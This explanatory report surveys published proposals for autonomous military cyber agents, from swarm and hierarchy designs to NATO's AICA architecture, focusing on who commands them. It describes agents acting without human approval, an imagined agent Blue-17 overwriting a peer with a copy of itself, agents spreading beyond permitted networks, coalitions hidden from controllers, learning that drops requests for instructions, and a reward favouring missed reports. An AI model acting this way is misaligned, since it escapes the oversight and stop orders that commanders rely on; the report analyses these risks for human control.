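# Autonomous cyber agents in military operations: swarms, machine speed and the division of command

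## What autonomous cyber agents, swarms and tempo mean

An autonomous cyber agent is software that observes a computer network, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without a person directing each step. Since the mid-2010s, researchers working for NATO and the US Army have proposed installing such agents on command networks, vehicles and weapons, chiefly to find and remove hostile software. Armed forces have also considered agents that would act inside an adversary's systems. Most of these proposals involve many agents working together, so their designers must decide how the agents divide the work and which decisions stay with people.

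The usual argument for handing decisions to software is that cyber operations move too fast for people to make every decision. This argument, the tempo claim, combines several different problems, which are easier to separate once "agent", "swarm" and "human control" have fixed meanings.

### Scripts, automated defences and agents

A script is a fixed list of commands, such as one that copies log files every night. If someone moves the log folder, the script fails, because nothing in it represents the purpose of the copying. An automated defence reacts to events, but only in ways its makers set in advance. An antivirus program, for example, compares files with the signatures of known malware (hostile software) and quarantines a match. Both can act in milliseconds with nobody watching, but software is an agent only if it also chooses between possible actions to pursue a goal.

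Definitions differ on how much more it must do. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, an article from a US Defense Department information centre, requires only that the software act without human intervention, which would include many automated defences. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) require much more in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, written for the NATO research group behind AICA, a design for an autonomous cyber-defence agent. They want software that starts campaigns without a trigger from a person or another program, judges the quality of its own work, learns from experience and cooperates with other agents and with people. It must also avoid harming the systems it defends, by calling a human supervisor, switching to a fail-safe mode or, when nothing else is possible, destroying itself. These were goals,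 and the paper acknowledges that NATO had no such capability at the time.

One way to build the part of an agent that chooses its actions is to train it through practice, usually in a simulated network. Developers assign a numerical reward to good outcomes, such as removing a hostile program, and a penalty to bad ones, such as interrupting an essential service. Over many runs, a learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to take the actions that scored higher. The trained agent can be quick, and small enough to run on a modest computer, but it typically picks from a fixed list of actions and may do badly on a network unlike the one it practised on.

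Some agents are built on a large language model, which has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing and code. Surrounding software gives the model a goal in ordinary language, runs the action it proposes, feeds back the result and repeats. Such an agent can attempt tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and write instructions for other agents in plain words. It is also slower at each step and sometimes makes false reports. Theron and colleagues wrote before such agents existed, and their requirements should be read with that in mind.

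### Defence and attack

Defensive cyber operations protect one's own networks, while offensive operations disrupt, damage or mislead an adversary's systems. Espionage fits neither category neatly, because the intruder enters a foreign system but prefers to leave it running.

For an agent, the difference is largely where it may act and who suffers from its mistakes. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, describe a defensive agent that may delete or quarantine software, but only on the computer where it resides and under rules of engagement. Even this agent may break a friendly computer or destroy important data. Kott and Stump would weigh that risk against the deaths an enemy could cause if the agent did not act.

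They are less consistent about attack. In one passage they expect munitions with cyber effects to stay under human control, because they assume combatants will respect a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. But in a picture caption they predict that autonomous agents will perform most cyber and electromagnetic actions, including offensive ones.

### In the loop and on the loop

An agent with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds "human out of the loop", for a weapon that selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator.

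These terms come from the debate on weapons, and they fit weapons better than software. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service equates this category with a human in the loop. A homing missile can qualify, because a person picks the target and the missile then guides itself there. With a cyber agent, many more decisions remain after a person picks the target. Cleaning one infected network may take hundreds of small actions, and "human in the loop" can mean that a person approves the overall goal once, approves every deletion, or approves only deletions on the most important machines.

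Under the directive, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A person who watches a screen but cannot react in time, or whose order to stop never arrives, is not supervising in this sense.

Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so its categories are used here only by analogy. They may also change. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the White House has told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The article also says that orders determine the degree of autonomy as much as engineering does, which applies to software too. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to complete a whole mission under supervision, yet the operator reportedly still makes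 the final decision to engage. A commander could just as easily make a cyber agent more autonomous by switching off its requests for approval.

### Swarms and hierarchies

Theron and colleagues distinguish two ways of organising a group of agents: a swarm and a hierarchy, which they call a cohort. Agents in a swarm coordinate horizontally, as equals with no permanent leader. Agents in a cohort coordinate vertically, through levels of authority. A cohort typically contains coordinating agents, which turn a goal into tasks and assign them, and executing agents, which carry out the tasks and report the results.

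If each of 100 agents can talk directly to every other, the group needs 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 links, since each link serves two agents. The same 100 agents need only 99 links if they are arranged as a tree, with one coordinating agent at the top, nine more below it and ten executing agents under each of the nine, because every agent except the top one has a single link upwards. With 200 agents, direct links between all of them would number 19,900, and a tree would need 199.

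The tree needs fewer links, but it is more vulnerable to failures. If an enemy disables one of the nine middle coordinators, ten executing agents lose contact with all other agents. If the top agent fails, the group splits into nine separate pieces. In the fully connected group, any agent can fail and the remaining 99 can still communicate directly. Designers can make a tree more resilient by including a rule for promoting a replacement. They can also give a swarm fewer links, since it seldom needs all of them. If each of the 100 agents communicates with only six neighbours, 300 links are enough, though a warning must then pass through several agents to cross the group.

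The structure also affects how a commander halts the agents. To halt a tree, the commander sends one order to the top and relies on the branches to carry it down. A swarm has no top, so the order must go to each member directly or spread from neighbour to neighbour.

The military idea of swarming is older than these designs. Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), in *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a study for the US Defense Department by the research organisation RAND, divided the history of fighting into four forms. In the melee, every man fights on his own. Massing uses rigid formations, and manoeuvre lets smaller units move separately towards a decisive point. The fourth, swarming, is "the systematic pulsing of force and/or fire by dispersed, internetted units", which strike from all directions at once. Their examples include Mongol horsemen and German submarine packs. *Swarming on the Battlefield*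 (Edwards, 2000), a companion study, analysed ten historical cases. For the future, Arquilla and Ronfeldt imagined "pods" of 40 to 45 soldiers with ten light vehicles, grouped in threes to form "clusters". They guessed that ten clusters could match an armoured division, but conceded that this estimate was very rough.

In this older usage, swarming is a way of attacking, while for Theron and colleagues a swarm is a way of coordinating. Either can exist without the other, since a force under tight central direction could strike from every side and a group of equals could stand guard. Arquilla and Ronfeldt doubted that a military swarm would, or should, do without central strategic control. They thought somebody had to keep "topsight", their term for a view of the whole campaign, without trying to manage every move. They expected mixtures, such as a hierarchy that uses networks for its tactical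 operations.

They were also wary of the fully connected network, which they thought was the hardest kind to organise and sustain. More messages do not always help. Their example is the French general d'Erlon, who received so many conflicting orders in the Waterloo campaign of 1815 that his corps marched back and forth between two battles and fought in neither. Too little communication is worse, because an enemy can defeat isolated units one by one.

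### When the members are software

Replacing soldiers with software removes several practical problems that worried Arquilla and Ronfeldt, who devoted pages to supplies, vehicles and the care of the wounded on a scattered battlefield. An operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, and two agents on different continents can cooperate much like two in the same room if a network connects them.

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* describes an imagined scenario, with no human intervention at any point, that shows both the convenience and the trouble of autonomy. An agent named Blue-17 detects what appears to be malware and requests instructions from its command node, but gets no answer because the enemy is interfering with communications. It then queries two peer agents, gets no reply in time and acts alone. Because its detection is uncertain, it first isolates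 the suspect program in a decoy environment. A late reply then arrives from one peer, Blue-23, with an invalid signature. Blue-17 classifies Blue-23 as compromised by an enemy and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

Because agents are easy to copy, they may spread beyond the network they are meant to protect. The article suggests requiring a certain number of other machines to authorize each copy, and forcing an agent that leaves its permitted area to delete itself. It leaves the effect of these measures to further research.

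Copies also share their faults. If Blue-17 mistakes a harmless program for a hostile one, its copy will probably make the same mistake, and an enemy who learns to fool one agent may have learned to fool them all. So agreement among a hundred copies is weak evidence that they are right. Arquilla and Ronfeldt saw the same trade-off in their pods. Identical units perform predictably, but a single change, such as the loss of friendly control of the air, could endanger them all. Mixed units spread the risk but hit less hard. For software, variety would require developing and testing several designs instead of one.

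### Three forms of the tempo claim

Theron and colleagues give three reasons for letting agents work mostly by themselves: cyber experts will be scarce on the battlefield, human reactions will be too slow, and connections may be poor or absent. Only the second reason is about speed, and any one of the three could be true while the others are false.

**Single actions are too fast for people.** Theron and colleagues argue that responses to an attack must begin at the operating speed of the systems under attack, which human deliberation cannot match. If a hostile program needs two seconds to spread from one computer to the next and an analyst needs a minute to read an alert, the program could spread thirty times before any analyst finished reading, however many were hired. People can still make decisions, but they must do so in advance by setting the rules under which the agent acts. They cannot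 approve each action at that speed, and they cannot supervise the agent effectively if the damage is done before anyone can intervene.

**The available people cannot handle every event.** Kott and Stump expect the number of connected devices in an army brigade to grow by several orders of magnitude, and they consider millions of devices per square kilometre plausible in a large city. The workload is a problem even if no single decision is urgent. If 10,000 devices each raised one alert a day, and each alert took a person ten minutes, the alerts would require about 1,667 hours of work daily, or some 208 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Extra staff would help with this problem, as would software that discards trivial alerts. People could keep the few decisions with grave consequences and delegate the rest.

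**Links to commanders may be cut.** An enemy may jam the radio, or a unit may keep silent to avoid detection. Kott and Stump conclude that centralised cyber defence, in which distant analysts study reports and send back remedies, is infeasible under such conditions. Their design lets a human controller observe, direct and modify the agent's actions, but they recognise that this will often be impossible. The agent must then decide for itself, even when events are few and slow. Unreliable communications also weaken the case for a swarm. Kott and Stump expect the agent to operate alone in most cases, because the enemy will be disrupting or watching the channels between agents.

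US weapons policy already makes some allowance for speed and numbers. Directive 3000.09 waives its special senior-level review for certain supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The waiver applies only if the weapon targets physical objects and its operator can still intervene. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's intentions must break off or obtain further input from its operator, but Blue-17 went ahead after requesting input and receiving none.

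## Published proposals for who commands the agents

To keep an agent out of Blue-17's position, a designer has to decide in advance who sets its goals, who assigns its tasks, who acts and who can stop the action. Five proposals published between 2011 and 2025 divide these roles differently. Researchers built only one, DigitalAnts, and their prototypes lacked a finished way for people to give the agents instructions.

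### DigitalAnts: people above a swarm

DigitalAnts began as civilian research, funded largely by the US Department of Energy. In *Ant-Based Cyber Security* (2011), Haack, Fink and colleagues described it as a way for separate organisations to defend infrastructure they all depend on. They thought existing defences placed people too far down the chain of control, where they had to make too many urgent decisions. They also saw that organisations do not want outsiders changing their computers. An internet provider might like to push security updates to its customers, but an update can break an old program that a customer needs. The defence therefore had to be fast and still obey rules that differ between organisations.

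Their design has one level of people and three of software:

- Supervisors are people. They set policy for one or more enclaves, an enclave being a group of networked computers that belongs to a single organisation.
- Sergeants are programs, one for each enclave. A Sergeant turns a Supervisor's guidance into rules for all the computers in the enclave and shows the Supervisor what is happening there.
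- Sentinels are programs that each protect one computer, or a set of similar computers, and apply the Sergeant's rules.
- Sensors are very simple programs that roam from computer to computer, each checking for one kind of problem.

A Sergeant is software, despite the military title, and the only human leader is the Supervisor. In this report's terms, Sergeants and Sentinels are coordinating agents, and Sensors are executing agents that work as a swarm.

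Suppose a Sensor that looks for unusual numbers of open files reaches a computer in an accounts office. The Sentinel there runs the check, and the number is far higher than on the computers the Sensor visited earlier. An intruder or a backup program might be responsible. If the Sentinel judges the finding harmless under current conditions, the Sensor moves on. Otherwise the Sentinel rewards the Sensor, which then leaves a trail on the next few computers it visits. Each computer records which neighbour the Sensor came from, so the trail leads back to the accounts office. Haack and colleagues call these records digital pheromone, after the scent trails of ants.

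Other Sensors that cross the trail usually follow it and check for other signs, such as an unusual rate of network connections or an overloaded processor. The Sentinel combines their findings with the computer's history, information from other Sentinels and the rules of the enclave, then decides whether there is a problem and devises possible solutions. If the evidence is still ambiguous, it queries a Supervisor.

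The Supervisor's guidance goes back down the same chain. The Sergeant converts it into rules for the whole enclave, and the Sentinels apply them. Sergeants and Sentinels also create new Sensors modelled on those that have earned the most rewards, so the swarm gradually shifts towards the checks that prove useful. The trail expires after a set time, which stops Sensors from following old information.

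This arrangement mostly puts the human on the loop. Supervisors may inspect and guide any part of the system, but Haack and colleagues discourage direct control because it would interfere with the swarm's ability to adapt. They do not describe an emergency stop.

Sergeants may negotiate service agreements with the Sergeants of other enclaves, and their owners could be liable for the results. Haack and colleagues therefore want a record of exactly what authority a Supervisor has delegated, such as the largest sum a Sergeant may spend. A program can easily check a spending limit, but a military rule such as "do not interrupt any service the commander needs" is much harder to check because the program must know which services the commander needs at that moment.

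The team built one simulation and two prototypes. The first prototype protected a small group of computers against a worm, a hostile program that spreads by itself. The second was lighter and ran on networked computers at the University of California, Davis, and on two research test beds. Its Sensors were only short messages naming a check to perform, and the Sentinels kept the code for it.

The published results come from the first prototype. Haack and colleagues modelled a traditional detector as one stationary agent on every computer. With 75 Sensors of each type for every 100 computers, the swarm found threats about as quickly as this detector and used 11% fewer processor cycles. The trails cut detection time by 34% compared with the same swarm when its Sensors wandered at random.

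Haack and colleagues call these results preliminary and do not say how many computers were involved. They leave larger networks and real-world attacks to later work. Even so, they conclude that their framework has greatly enhanced the security of critical infrastructure, a claim that goes well beyond what they measured.

The experiments also provide little evidence about command. The team had built conceptual displays for Supervisors but had not yet built the interface that would turn human guidance into rules, or studied whether people could use it. The second prototype could not authenticate Sensors, so its Sentinels could not reliably tell genuine Sensors from forged ones, a weakness that would be unacceptable in a military network.

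### Tyugu on weapons that plan for themselves

Light supervision is riskier when the agents are weapons. Enn Tyugu, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, examined that problem in *Command and Control of Cyber Weapons*, a paper in the 2012 proceedings of the 4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict, run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE). He argued that armed forces would have to extend command and control, which they had always understood as something between people, to software that makes its own plans.

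In his account, a human commander states general goals and gives some initial orders, and each agent works out its own specific goals and detailed plan. When several agents cooperate, they negotiate among themselves, so no person assigns individual tasks. This weakens the commander's control over any single agent.

Tyugu describes such an agent in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme that computer scientists borrowed from the philosophy of human action. Beliefs are the agent's picture of the situation, desires are situations it would like to bring about, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing. The human terms are a convenience, and Tyugu warns against assuming that agents will behave as people do.

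Tyugu expects misunderstood commands to be the most common fault but also the easiest to prevent in principle, because designers can keep the language of orders simple and check it thoroughly. A misread situation is harder to prevent because the agent may encounter networks that its designers knew little about. False information can also make an agent misread its situation. Tyugu's example is the American RQ-170 drone that Iran was reported to have captured in 2011. According to one explanation, which he treats as unconfirmed, someone fed the drone false position data. In that case, its control system could have worked perfectly and still sent it to the wrong place.

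An agent can also get its priorities wrong. Tyugu suggests that designers might one day sort many priorities into a few groups and let one function of the agent's current state set all the priorities in each group. He compares these functions to emotions. With 200 priorities in five equal groups, one false alarm could change 40 priorities at once. Tyugu likens acting on a false alarm to human panic.

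When agents work in groups, Tyugu worries most about unwanted coalitions, in which agents with too much freedom join forces in ways their commanders never intended. Human controllers would see only part of the communication between the agents and might not notice. He illustrates this with an invented future in which, by 2045, agents from several countries appear to have started a cyber conflict by themselves, and diplomats have to resolve it. He presents this as an extreme possibility and gives no example of real software forming such a coalition.

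His main remedies are strict constraints on what agents may do and careful testing before use. He would also restrict agents to types of system that their designers know. For emergencies, he suggests messages that reach all agents at once, a built-in way to force an agent to destroy itself, and automatic self-destruction if an agent receives no messages from its controllers for a certain time.

Self-destruction after lost contact makes more sense for offensive agents than for defensive ones, because it limits the harm from an offensive agent that has escaped its controllers. But Kott and Stump want defensive agents because an enemy may cut the links to commanders. If those agents deleted themselves after an hour without contact, an enemy could remove the defence by jamming the radio for an hour. A longer time limit would make jamming less useful but let a faulty agent run longer.

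A working stop order has dangers too. In 2011 US authorities shut down Coreflood, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). They obtained a court order, took over communication with its control servers and sent shutdown commands to the infected computers. The case shows that a stop order can work on a large scale. Tyugu concludes from it that control servers can be easy for another party to take over, which should trouble any commander who relies on a similar channel.

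A more basic problem, which Tyugu acknowledges, is that nobody could be certain that the agents would obey their constraints. Certainty would require formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program will behave correctly in every possible case, and he considers this practically impossible for intelligent cyber weapons. Testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. Even if ten agents had only ten possible states each, far fewer than real agents would have, the group would have 10 billion possible combinations, and trying one per second would take more than 300 years.

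In *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons*, Tyugu (2013) again traced the risk of wrong behaviour to misunderstood commands and misread situations.

### Guarino on agents for attack

In 2013 Alessandro Guarino of StudioAG considered how states might use autonomous agents offensively, for espionage and destructive operations. By his definition, an agent must pursue a goal over time, keep an internal model of its surroundings and learn from experience, possibly changing its own goals. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, did not qualify because it could not learn and its makers had set its targeting criteria in advance. In a later position paper, *Internal Architecture for Software Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Guarino still knew of no unclassified software that met the full definition.

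Guarino distinguishes between monolithic and decentralised agents. A monolithic agent is a single program, or a set of parts that cannot work independently. A decentralised agent consists of many similar, simpler components that share information and act together, with no coordinating agent above them. Guarino favours the decentralised form for its resilience, but as with any swarm, a stop order would have to reach every component.

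Guarino wanted commanders to state the goal and the targets precisely before launch, but expected them to be tempted to let agents pursue targets of opportunity. In 2013 he left open whether an agent should only report back or also accept new orders during its mission. But in the later paper he argues that nobody will deploy an agent without some means of control, for both practical and legal reasons, and that controllers should be able to send updated intelligence, a new goal or an order to self-destruct. He calls this a complex problem. Secrecy makes it harder, because each message to or from a hidden agent gives the defenders another chance to discover it.

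Guarino argued that agents would make attacks cheaper and therefore more attractive. Attackers would need less information at the start because the agent would gather its own, and it could then work for long periods without supervision. Guarino also thought states would more readily adopt an offensive posture when they expected to lose few lives, little money and little political standing.

Guarino gave no figures for the cost of developing an agent or running an operation. If Tyugu is right about testing, an agent that a commander could trust might be expensive. Guarino later conceded that combining all the pieces was proving harder than expected.

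The first legal problem is deciding who is responsible for what an agent does. The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against one another. Suppose a state sends an agent to copy files and the agent, following its own plan, disables a power station. The state did not order the damage, and the agent's makers may not have known which system it would affect. Guarino asked whether the law should treat the agent as acting on the state's behalf, much as it treats an official. If it does not, leaders could avoid blame by making their agents more autonomous. Guarino thought autonomous agents would give military leaders the broadest possible deniability.

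The laws of war also require attackers to spare civilians as far as possible. Guarino thought this should not be difficult for a software agent, because its makers can confine it to certain network addresses or to systems with a certain technical profile. That seems too optimistic, because a hospital and a military base may use identical equipment, and an agent that misreads its situation, as in Tyugu's case, could mistake one for the other. A list of permitted addresses is a firmer limit than a technical profile, but only while the list is correct.

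Guarino also suggested that a treaty might require identifying marks in an agent's code, like the national markings on military aircraft. But he listed greater anonymity as one of the attractions of autonomous attack, and a state that wanted anonymity would have little reason to mark its agents.

Lawyers have since discussed such questions at greater length in NATO CCDCOE's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). Guarino, with Kott, Thomas and colleagues, co-wrote *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), a workshop report from the NATO group behind AICA. AICA's designers considered both swarms and cohorts.

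### Command nodes or self-directing teams

Two more recent proposals are based on the view that rigid military hierarchies are too slow for cyber operations. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes delegating authority to software within explicit limits. Major Joe Hap, a US Air Force intelligence officer writing in a personal capacity in December 2025, proposes delegating it to small teams of people instead.

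Salmond and colleagues at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, argue that computer networks contain too many different parts, change too easily and run too fast for people to understand them fully. They draw on the principle of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Under this principle, commanders need enough knowledge, resources and procedures to match the complexity of what they are trying to control. An organisation can meet this requirement by increasing its capacity or narrowing the problem.

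In one proposal, the command nodes are software, and each has authority over a part of the network small enough for it to handle. Adding nodes increases the capacity of the whole organisation. The human commander states the intended result and the limits of each node's authority in a form that software can interpret. The node then plans, carries out and monitors the operation by itself. Nodes divide the work among themselves and settle conflicts by negotiation.

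For example, a commander might put one node in charge of the workstations in a headquarters and another in charge of the mail server. Before the first node can cut infected workstations off from the server, it has to reach an agreement with the second, which has orders to keep mail running. The commander would give those orders beforehand and would not have to approve each disconnection.

Salmond and colleagues accept that their proposal means deliberately giving machines authority and responsibility, which they call "perhaps confronting". They see why commanders might prefer to keep all decisions at the top, since a small technical action can spread across borders and have strategic consequences. But a top-level headquarters cannot understand every network in detail, so in practice it would approve only operations with strategic aims, and smaller units would go without support.

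They insist on autonomy "at least at the lowest levels of control", but not necessarily above them. They also point out that some offensive operations take many months or even years to prepare. A commander therefore has plenty of time to decide whether to begin such an operation, even if its final steps happen at machine speed. On this account, the tempo claim applies to particular stages of an operation, not to the decision to start a long-prepared one.

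The weak point is that a commander can limit what each node has permission to touch without limiting the effects of its actions. Salmond and colleagues stress that networks depend on one another and that small changes can have unintended consequences far away. The workstation node might stay within its permissions and still cut off a service in another building. The nodes are also software, so an enemy can attack them.

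Salmond and colleagues want a clear definition of how human commanders interact with the nodes, but they do not supply one or explain how a person would withdraw a node's authority halfway through an operation. They built nothing and leave solutions to future work.

Hap's slogan is "catalysts, not commanders", and both words refer to people. He opens with a fictional attack in which hackers use autonomous agents to break into a cable company, then reappear elsewhere within minutes whenever the defenders shut them out. The defenders spend weeks on centralised planning and learn very little. The image in his title comes from *The Starfish and the Spider*, a book about organisations by Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom. A spider dies if it loses its head, but a starfish can regrow a lost limb.

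Hap wants US Cyber Command to become more decentralised, like a starfish. He would form small teams of operators, analysts, software engineers and linguists to hunt and disrupt threats "without layers of approval". A catalyst would start the work, remove obstacles and then step back. The teams would choose their own tasks, guided by the shared mission of defending the country's networks at machine speed. They would use artificial intelligence, but Hap does not say which decisions it could make or who could call off a team that was making a mistake.

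Hap's only evidence is the US Joint Special Operations Command in Iraq, which struggled against small Al Qaeda cells until General Stanley McChrystal gave its units a common picture of events and let them act without waiting for permission. Hap says this proved that a networked force can beat a networked enemy, but his brief account includes no measurements and doesn't separate the effect of the new organisation from other causes. McChrystal also remained in charge, and the shared picture resembles the "topsight" that Arquilla and Ronfeldt considered essential. The example is therefore better evidence for having a commander who delegates than for having no commander.

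Removing layers of approval would save a team two hours if its requests normally waited half an hour in each of four offices. That could help against attackers who return within minutes or hours, but not against programs that spread faster than anyone can read an alert. To act at machine speed, Hap's teams would have to delegate some decisions to software, and they would then need written limits like those Salmond and colleagues describe.

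The proposals could be combined by having a self-directing team supervise several command nodes. The team would still need a way to avoid conflicts with other teams, because two groups unaware of each other in the same foreign network could easily ruin each other's operations. Salmond and colleagues expect government agencies to coordinate for this reason. Hap relies on shared information and a common purpose. These may be enough for a few teams that know one another, but they become harder to sustain as the number of teams grows. Researchers have compared hierarchies of agents with other arrangements in simulated networks, but simulations of software cannot settle how Cyber Command should organise its people.

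## NATO's design for an autonomous cyber-defence agent

In September 2016 NATO's Science and Technology Organization started a research group, IST-152, to work out what components a single defensive agent would need. Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory chaired the group, and scientists from 11 countries took part over the next three years. They named their agent the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA).

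The group's main product was a reference architecture, a general plan of an agent's parts and the information they exchange. NATO members buy their own equipment, and their agents are more likely to work together if they follow the same plan. The group published an initial version in March 2018, which Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) expanded in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*.

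Kott and colleagues limited the problem to a single vehicle, ship or drone with at least one computer that an enemy has entered or may have entered. AICA hunts hostile programs that are already inside; it does not keep intruders out or repair vulnerabilities in friendly software. To support the assumption that an enemy may already be inside, they cite a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that nearly all major weapon programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission.

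### The argument that autonomy is necessary

In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army*, Kott (2018) expects robotic vehicles, munitions, sensors and planning programs to make up a growing share of an army's equipment in ground warfare between 2035 and 2050. Each contains computers that an enemy can attack. They will also come from many manufacturers and behave in different ways, so a defender can't rely on fixed assumptions about what is normal.

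His second premise is that specialists will be scarce. Soldiers will be few, widely dispersed and busy with other duties. A vehicle's crew probably won't have the skill or time to investigate a hostile program, and some vehicles will have no crew.

The third premise is about tempo. Kott expects battles between large numbers of robots to move quickly. Théron and Kott (2019) add in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* that hostile software may also become autonomous, finding its own targets and planning its own attacks once inside a network. They think the speed, scale and complexity of such attacks would overwhelm human defenders.

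Finally, conventional cyber defence relies on distant analysts, and jamming or radio silence will often cut the link to them. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), an overview of the concept, adds that malware could falsify the messages from a remotely monitored system, so the analysts might believe a compromised vehicle was healthy.

The argument depends mostly on the second and fourth premises. If a vehicle has no specialist on board and no link to one, only software can deal with an intrusion before the vehicle returns, even if the attack is slow. The tempo premise has much weaker support, because the group offers no measurements of how fast attacks on vehicles unfold. The only detailed timeline in the AICA report is in the Blue-17 story, which the editors reprint as an appendix, and its durations are invented. Blue-17 detects suspicious activity after 0.2 seconds and blocks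 it after 12. It spends about 9.8 of the 11.8 seconds in between waiting for replies.

The argument also applies to fewer systems than Kott's broad language suggests. Theron and colleagues would leave office systems, and command networks in peaceful conditions, to ordinary sensors and staffed security centres. They want autonomous agents for weapons, communications equipment and command systems in combat.

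Kott concedes that building such an autonomous agent was beyond the AI of 2018. The agent would have to learn from very few examples, some of them planted by the enemy, on a small processor with little electrical power. It could not use distant computers, because the jamming that cuts it off from analysts would cut it off from those computers too. Agents built on large language models have since become much better at planning, but they usually need far more computing power than a small device can supply.

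Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar are more doubtful in another appendix to the AICA report, where they consider it debatable whether autonomous agents justify the extra training, new procedures and certification for platforms with unreliable connections. An army could accept all of Kott's premises and still connect fewer devices, or keep a way to operate the important ones manually.

### What the agent does, from sensing to learning

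The agent first collects data from system logs, network traffic and important files, and checks its own condition. It then compares these data with the platform's normal behaviour and with known signs of attack. The designers think this comparison should be feasible because most army systems have precisely defined operating conditions, which makes abnormal behaviour easier to recognise.

But looking for the enemy can reveal the agent. Hostile software may notice its requests for data, so Kott and colleagues suggest that the agent request data only when necessary. They acknowledge that an agent following this policy may cut itself off from outside orders, which would make it much less useful.

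When the agent finds a problem, its planning component looks for responses. It uses two functions:

- *f*ₐ takes the current state of the platform and returns the actions that are possible in that state.
- *f*w takes a state and an action and returns the states that could follow, with their probabilities if the agent can estimate them.

In the designers' example, the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and the agent detects an unfamiliar radio transmission. The function *f*ₐ might return three options: do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. If the agent shuts down one radio, *f*w might predict that a weapon will malfunction. The agent then applies both functions to each predicted state, which produces a tree of possible futures.

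The tree soon becomes too large to search in full. With three possible actions at each step and two possible results for each action, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 paths through five steps. With 20 actions there are 40⁵, or about 102 million paths. The agent must therefore discard most branches early, and it may discard the best one.

The action-selection component compares the remaining plans with the agent's goals, such as keeping the crew safe, protecting information and completing the mission. The importance of each goal can change with the situation. In an emergency, the component selects one of the first plans it receives, even though a better one might arrive later.

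If the agent can't reach a conclusion alone, it may consult other agents, a command node or a person. Agents first authenticate each other and exchange lists of what they can do. They can then accept a proposal, reject it or make another. For example, agent A might warn agent B that a service running on both their computers is malicious. B may stop the service immediately, finish its current plan first, agree on condition that A takes over one of B's tasks, or ignore the warning. A has no authority to order B to act. The designers mention that one agent might have some form of tactical superiority over others but do not develop the idea.

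The agent carries out its plan with the powers of a system administrator. It can remove programs, change settings, restore files and set up decoys, such as a false password file that triggers an alarm when an intruder opens it. Each action should either finish completely or change nothing. Afterwards the agent checks whether the action ran and whether it had the intended effect. If something has gone wrong, it adjusts the plan or asks for help.

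The last function, learning, uses records of earlier actions, observations and results. In one simple version, the agent searches for a past episode that began like the present one. Suppose it has just taken actions 13 and 76, and it finds an episode in which actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 led to a result valued at 0.83. If the agent needs a value of at least 0.75, it will take actions 6 and 52 next.

Learning could also weaken human control. Michael De Lucia, Allison Newcomb and Kott, who wrote the Blue-17 story, do not want Blue-17 to conclude from experience that asking its command node for instructions is usually pointless, though that would be true if the enemy often jammed the link.

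AGENTX, a small example agent in the AICA report, shows how difficult it is to reward good judgement about asking for help. Alessandro Guarino, Jana Komárková and James Rowell designed it to manage decoy servers and call other agents or people when it detects an attack. One part of its reward is *c* × *J*/*F*, where *J* is the number of justified calls for help, *F* is the number of false alarms and *c* sets the weight of this part. If there are 100 attacks, an agent that reports 90 of them and raises 30 false alarms has a *J*/*F* ratio of 3, while one that reports only 10 and raises two false alarms has a ratio of 5. This part of the reward therefore favours the agent that fails to report 90 attacks, though other parts might offset this.

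Kott and colleagues leave open how much an agent should learn during a mission. It might use only what its makers loaded beforehand, collect information for later study without changing its behaviour, or change its behaviour and even its goals. The more it changes, the less its earlier tests reveal about it. The designers therefore want new ways to certify agents after training.

### A vehicle that has lost contact

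Two examples from Kott and colleagues, an infected vehicle and an agent whose question gets no answer, can be combined into one case:

1. During maintenance, a hostile program enters the vehicle management system, which controls driving. The agent notices nothing.
2. On the battlefield, the program becomes active and connects to the battle management system, which handles orders and reports. The agent detects an unusual connection and marks both systems as suspect.
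3. A check shows that someone or something has altered the battle management system. The agent becomes more confident that the enemy has compromised it.
4. The program tries to enter the communication system. The agent detects the attempt but not its success.
5. The agent sends headquarters a question: should it remove the suspicious program? No reply comes.
6. The agent decides for itself.

At step 6 the agent has marked the vehicle's radio as only suspect, although the enemy already controls it. Headquarters may be silent because of jamming or because the hostile program blocked the agent's question. A reply could also be false, so the agent accepts only authenticated ones. The designers do not say how long it should wait for one.

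The decision depends heavily on the priorities that people gave the agent before the mission. Suppose it can restore the altered file from a backup or shut down the whole computer system, and it scores the expected result of each option from 0 to 1. These numbers are invented:

| Option | Crew safety | Mission | Removing the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the file | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shut down the system | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

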